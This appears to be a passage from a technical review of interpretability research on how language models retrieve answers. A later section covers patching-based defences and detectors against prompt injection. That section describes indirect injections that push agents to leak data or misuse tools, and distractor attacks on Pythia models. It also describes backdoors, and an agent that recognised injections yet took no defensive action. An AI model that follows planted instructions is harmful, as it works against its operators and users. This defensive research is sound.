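After a model selects an item, it still has to bring it to the output. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied tool calls, looked for heads that copy words from long texts. They inserted a short sentence, the "needle", into an unrelated text and asked about it. A head counts as copying a token from the needle if it attends to that token more than any other when the model generates it. The head's retrieval score is the proportion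 of the needle's tokens that it copies.

The researchers tested models from four families, running about 600 such tests on each model. Only about 3% to 6% of the heads had a score above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads reduced it much less. They call retrieval heads universal because every long-context model they examined has them, though their locations differ between families.

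They found that in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads were active in every context tested, while weaker ones responded only to certain words. For a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, some heads copied the part about the sandwich and others the part about the park. Pythia may also have a core of heads that are active in every context, with its city-specific heads among those that vary. An average overlap wouldn't reveal such a core.

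Instructions may also affect which heads take part. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) saved the residual stream at the last token of an instruction and inserted it before a query that had no instruction. In OLMo-2 models, these "instruction vectors" helped recover the answer, and patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers traced how information travelled from the instruction to the answer, they found that for three of four instructions, head activity was nearly identical in layers 0 to 3 and diverged later, so they describe the vectors as "circuit selectors".

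This resembles the low overlap between different questions in Pythia-2.8b, but the evidence that the vector selects these paths is limited. Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the paths only in models with 1 billion parameters, by following each head's strongest attention, and did not intervene on them. They found that later activity differs between instructions, but did not establish whether the vector causes the difference.

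Fetching also depends on tokens other than the last. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B read a name only within a fixed window of layers. Windows in the second half of the model produced the name, but none in the first half did. The largest contributions came from two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and the other near the end. When they stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model gave a different form of it almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". Late layers copy the name, but they rely on information that earlier layers stored at other tokens.

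### Request, pointer, answer

A model can also complete part of the search before the last token. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each image was a row of four panels containing different shapes, each with a letter inside. The prompt was a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" followed by "Answer:".

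Variengien and Winsor designed their pairs of prompts to separate a request from a pointer, which records where the answer is. Suppose the source prompt asks about a heart in the second panel. The model will give the letter inside the target prompt's heart, wherever it is, if the patch carries the request, or the letter in the target's second panel, whatever shape is there, if the patch carries a pointer.

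Patching at the final colon changed almost nothing up to layer 20. Between layers 23 and 29, the patch carried a pointer, most often at layer 24 (79% of cases), and from layer 30 it carried the finished answer. It carried the request in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer, so request-patching at the last token is almost absent here. The request took effect earlier, at the word "star", where 16 "binding heads" matched it against the image and produced the pointer. Another 16 heads brought the pointer to the colon, where 32 "gaze heads" used it to read the letter.

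The request still comes before the answer, but the model combines the request with the context before either reaches the last token. Text models may do something similar. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), patching the last token also revealed a span of layers with information about how items are bound together, followed by layers with the retrieved answer. This is relevant to Variengien's open question about binding IDs. Factual recall looks closer to ORION's two stages. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports the same order as Geva and colleagues, with the relation taking effect at the final token in middle layers and the entity only in late ones.

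ORION's three possible answers don't include a separate one for a pointer to an element's position. If two stories mention their elements in the same order, a pointer to the second element can give the same output as a request for the city. If the orders differ, the pointer should fail to find the city. Sen Sharma and colleagues tracked the pointer and the request separately in Llama-70B and found a positional signal that was weaker than the request.

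None of the studies of filter heads, retrieval heads, instruction vectors or vision-language models cites *Look Before You Leap*. They provide separate evidence about retrieval and do not extend the paper, although the filter-head and vision-language teams share two members, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau.

The vision-language results also suggest how a model could have both stable and variable heads. When Gandikota and colleagues asked about colours or drawn objects instead of shapes, the queries of the same binding heads still carried the request, in 99% of cases for colours and 82% for drawn objects. The heads that read the answer were more specialised. A search on tasks that required naming a shape or an object found partly different gaze heads. When the answer was a three-letter word, patching what the original 32 heads read from the image transferred the whole word in only 1.4% of cases.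 Pythia's city-specific heads could be similarly specialised, reading the answer downstream of heads that carry many different requests. Testing this would require patching the queries of Pythia's heads, because the heads' direct effects on the output can't show which heads carry the request.

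## Using a trusted prompt to resist injected instructions

If a saved request can replace the one in another prompt, it might also replace one that someone has tampered with. Variengien and Winsor tried this as a defence against prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input leads it to do something its operator did not intend. The defence worked well on one simple question. A related method for detecting injections mostly failed when the planted answer happened to be correct.

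An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in outside material, such as a web page or an email. An AI agent that follows it might leak private data or misuse a tool. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, say the problem arises because models process trusted instructions and outside data through the same layers as one sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between them.

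Variengien and Winsor present their defence as a proof of concept for "scalable internal oversight". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems when it is impractical or impossible for people to check every output. Internal oversight is their term for supervising how a model arrives at an output. The output alone may not show whether a model gave an answer because the text supports it or because the user seems to want it. A related problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022. It means flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process, without having to understand the whole model.

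### One checked prompt

The experiment uses ORION's basic question-answering task, and every prompt asks for the city where the story takes place. The trusted input is a story followed by this question. A person can confirm that it contains no injection and that the model answers correctly. The untrusted inputs also contain a distractor between the story and the question, a passage meant to make the model name a different city.

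Variengien and Winsor run the model on a single trusted prompt and save the last token's residual stream at L2, the layer where request-patching is strongest. They copy it into every untrusted run, so that the later layers search the untrusted story with a clean request. The trusted prompt's answer is never a possible answer to an untrusted prompt, so the patch can't succeed by carrying over a finished answer.

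Variengien and Winsor tested two models, Pythia-410m and Pythia-12b, and wrote a different distractor that worked against each. The one for the small model mentions another story set in a different city. The one for the large model repeats a false statement in Russian about the story's setting. A control distractor contains a direct order to give a certain answer, which neither model obeys.

| Accuracy (%) | No distractor | Small-model distractor | Large-model distractor | Control distractor |
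|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 97 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Pythia-410m, patched | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b, patched | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

The patch raises accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in the small model and from 15.5% to 97.5% in the large one, Pythia-12b, each on the distractor that works against it. On the other distractor, Pythia-12b's accuracy falls from 90.5% to 89.5%. It also loses 2 points with no distractor and 1.5 on the control. These small losses contradict the 2023 version of *Look Before You Leap*, which states that the patch causes no change on control inputs.

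The direct order failed, which shows that this test differs greatly from current attacks. Both Pythia models are base models, and the successful distractors exploit their tendency to repeat patterns. A model trained to follow instructions is vulnerable to direct orders, and the experiment doesn't show whether the patch would help against them.

### A clean request and a corrupted context

A LessWrong commenter found the success surprising, reasoning that if a model represents the request and the context separately, adding text to the context shouldn't damage the request. Alexandre Variengien replied that the distractor is designed to look like a request to the model, not to change the story's content. Variengien guessed that the model ends up with an instruction to find whatever word followed a certain phrase, instead of one to find the city. The patch overwrites that instruction with the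 clean request.

However, the patch changes nothing at earlier positions, so if an attacker edited the story to name a false city, the model would retrieve that city even with a clean request. Variengien and Winsor therefore describe the supervision as partial and say they can't ensure that the model processes the context correctly.

This line is hard to draw even in Variengien and Winsor's experiment. A false statement about where the story takes place, like the one in the large-model distractor, could count as part of the context. The patch still overcame it, but a more plausible falsehood in the language of the story might be harder to separate from the facts.

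### Two tests for an anomaly

Variengien and Winsor also used the patch to detect distractors. If a model is already carrying out the right request, replacing it with the same request from the trusted input should make no difference. With t for the trusted input and u for an untrusted one, they define two tests:

A(u): M(u | z(n, L2) ← z(n, L2)(t)) ≠ M(u)

B(u): M(t | z(n, L2) ← z(n, L2)(u)) ≠ M(t)

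Test A copies the trusted request into the untrusted run and flags the prompt if the model's answer changes. Test B copies the untrusted request into the trusted run and flags the prompt if the answer to the trusted question changes. Neither test requires knowing the answer to the untrusted prompt. Variengien and Winsor also report how often at least one test flags a prompt.

| Flagged by A or B (%) | Effective distractor | No distractor | Control distractor |
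|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, base data | 80 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-12b, base data | 94 | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m, collision data | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Pythia-12b, collision data | 36 | 6 | 21 |

In the base data, the distractor names a wrong city. Together, the tests catch 94% of the effective distractors in Pythia-12b, with false alarms on 6% of clean prompts. In Pythia-410m, they catch 80%, with false alarms on 16% of clean prompts.

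Test A also helps to explain the small model's remaining errors. The test flags 70.5% of the prompts with the effective distractor, the same share that the patch corrects. Pythia-410m got none of these prompts right before the patch, so the patch must have left its wrong answer unchanged in the other 29.5%. The distractor still determined the answer in those cases, perhaps because the later layers continued to read it.

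Test B can detect a distractor that has little effect on the answer. The large-model distractor leaves Pythia-410m's accuracy at 84%, yet test B flags 76% of these prompts. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the distractor substantially changes the model's internal state without changing its most probable answer. Flagging such a prompt is a success if the operator wants to detect any injection, but a false alarm if the operator wants to detect only injections that have worked.

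### When the planted answer is correct

In the collision dataset, the distractor names the city where the story takes place. The model gives the right answer whether it takes the city from the story or from the distractor, so only its internal state could show which it used. The detection rate on this dataset falls to 36% for Pythia-12b and 6% for Pythia-410m, whose effective distractor is flagged less often than a clean prompt.

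Test A is almost useless on these prompts, because restoring the right request leads to the same city. Test B does not have this problem, but its detection rate for Pythia-12b still drops from 81.5% to 29%. Variengien and Winsor say the technique may fail to recognise the distractor's mechanism, or the mechanism may differ when the two answers coincide. They had assumed that a distractor which controls the output when it names a wrong city also controls it when it names the right one. If that is false, many of the missed cases may be prompts that the model answered properly. Nobody knows which mechanism the model used on a given prompt, so the missed cases can't show which explanation is right.

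Later research suggests that detection isn't always harder when two mechanisms give the same answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors only on easy prompts with the first set of names, then tested whether the detectors could flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous prompt higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

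One of these detectors measured how far a prompt's activations were from the trusted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average AUROC was 0.750 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.712 where they gave different ones. But the name in the prompt differs in both cases, so the detector may be reacting to the name rather than the rule. When Johnston and colleagues used more names to make this shortcut harder, detection generally worsened. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, many were nearly perfect at arithmetic and close to chance on several other subjects.

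Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare losses instead of activations. They make many small changes to a model's parameters and measure whether its loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the new input depends on a different mechanism. They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden responses that a model learns in training and gives when a trigger appears. When the model had to infer the trigger from a person's biography, their method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors.

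In an image classifier, the method also separated genuine members of a class from triggered images that the model had put in the same class, a task similar to the collision problem. The method takes more compute than a single run, and Keenan and colleagues note that users must trust the mechanism behind each reference example as well as its output. The same problem applies to Variengien and Winsor's trusted input, because a person can check its text and answer but not whether the model found the answer in the intended way.

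### The claim to be first

Variengien and Winsor write in both versions that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first demonstration that scalable internal oversight is feasible. The 2023 version presents detection in the main text as one of three goals. The ICLR version moves detection to an appendix and keeps the accuracy results in the main text, which better fits the strength of the evidence.

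Even so, the claim is broad for an experiment with one question, two models from the same family and single-token answers. The question is easy for people, so the experiment doesn't test oversight of problems that people can't solve. The operator needs access to the model's internals and must also know in advance what the user is asking, because the patch makes every run answer the trusted question. The "single input" also excludes the prompts with known answers needed to find L2, although an operator could find the layer once and reuse it.

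Earlier in 2023, Belrose and colleagues had published a detector, trained only on clean prompts, for prompt injection in Pythia models. It estimated the probability of each answer option from each layer's residual stream, and flagged prompts where these estimates changed unusually from layer to layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and again found good detection on five easier classification tasks. Belrose and colleagues' detector also monitored a model's internals without labelled attacks, so Variengien and Winsor's clearest novelty is that they correct the answer using a single trusted prompt.

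Variengien and Winsor did not compare their method with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They argue that probes need a labelled dataset and that attackers can craft inputs to evade them. They think it plausible that their method detects changes of mechanism more faithfully, since it uses the model's own division of the task. They did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

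### From one question to a working system

The ICLR version of *Look Before You Leap* sets out four steps towards real use. The operator would first look for prompts that apply a fixed kind of task to changing material, such as translating documents or answering questions about web pages. The system would then isolate the request, combine it with safe material to create a trusted input, and patch the request while the model writes a multi-token answer.

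Each step after the first has an unsolved part. Requests such as "summarise these key points" are more complex than asking for a city, and the system must separate their meaning from their wording. It must also generate trusted inputs automatically and keep them representative of the user's prompt. Automatic generation removes the human check that made the original input trusted, unless people approve the safe material in advance.

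Longer answers raise another difficulty because the last token position moves with every new word. Suppose a model has written half a summary of an untrusted report. A vector saved at the start of a trusted run would not reflect this progress, and one saved halfway through the trusted summary might carry content from the wrong document. Variengien and Winsor say researchers still need to find out whether the request and context remain separable as the model writes.

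### Later detectors that read activations

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, found a simpler way to get a clean reference for an arbitrary request. They use the user's own task as the trusted reference, so nobody has to write a matching prompt. They record the last token's activations after the model has read the task, and again after it has also read the outside text. A linear probe then classifies the difference between the two, the "activation delta", to detect "task drift", a change in the model's perceived task.

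Their evidence is much broader than Variengien and Winsor's. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and the best probe for each reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. The test data included kinds of attack absent from training. For a yes-or-no test like "A or B", AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean prompts left unflagged. On the base data, that gives 0.94 for Pythia-12b and 0.82 for Pythia-410m. On the collision data, it gives 0.65 for Pythia-12b and 0.45 for Pythia-410m. The prompts are too different for a direct comparison, but these figures are no evidence that request-patching detects injections better than a probe.

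The probes need labelled data, which Abdelnabi and colleagues produced easily by inserting instructions into existing texts. Their dataset has over 500,000 examples, but a probe trained on 5% of the training data still scored 0.9986. On a harder private dataset, a probe scored 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after. The probes only detect injected instructions, whereas request-patching also supplies a corrected answer.

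High scores of this kind can be misleading. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied probes on one vision-language model that operates a computer. They found that separating clean from attacked inputs almost perfectly did not show that a probe had detected malicious content, because simpler differences between the inputs could account for much of the score. One such difference is length, since injected text makes a prompt longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried to rule this out by including longer documents in their tests.

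A detection method may also detect an injection without showing whether the model will follow it. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on two open models from 2026, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, and three of the methods show the contrast.

| AUROC, successful / failed attacks | What it measures | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it |
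|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injection in the last token's residual stream | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that an agent has met an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

PIShield detects failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection may both leave a clear trace and be easy for the model to reject. The exposure probe comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues. They examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

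The comparison covers only one prompt format, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt some methods to it. They also warn that the scores may reflect differences in wording or length between successful and failed attacks. They recommend that future work use causal interventions, which include activation patching. Test A is a simple example, since it shows whether restoring the user's request would change the model's output. It can't detect an attacker's influence when the planted answer is also the correct one.
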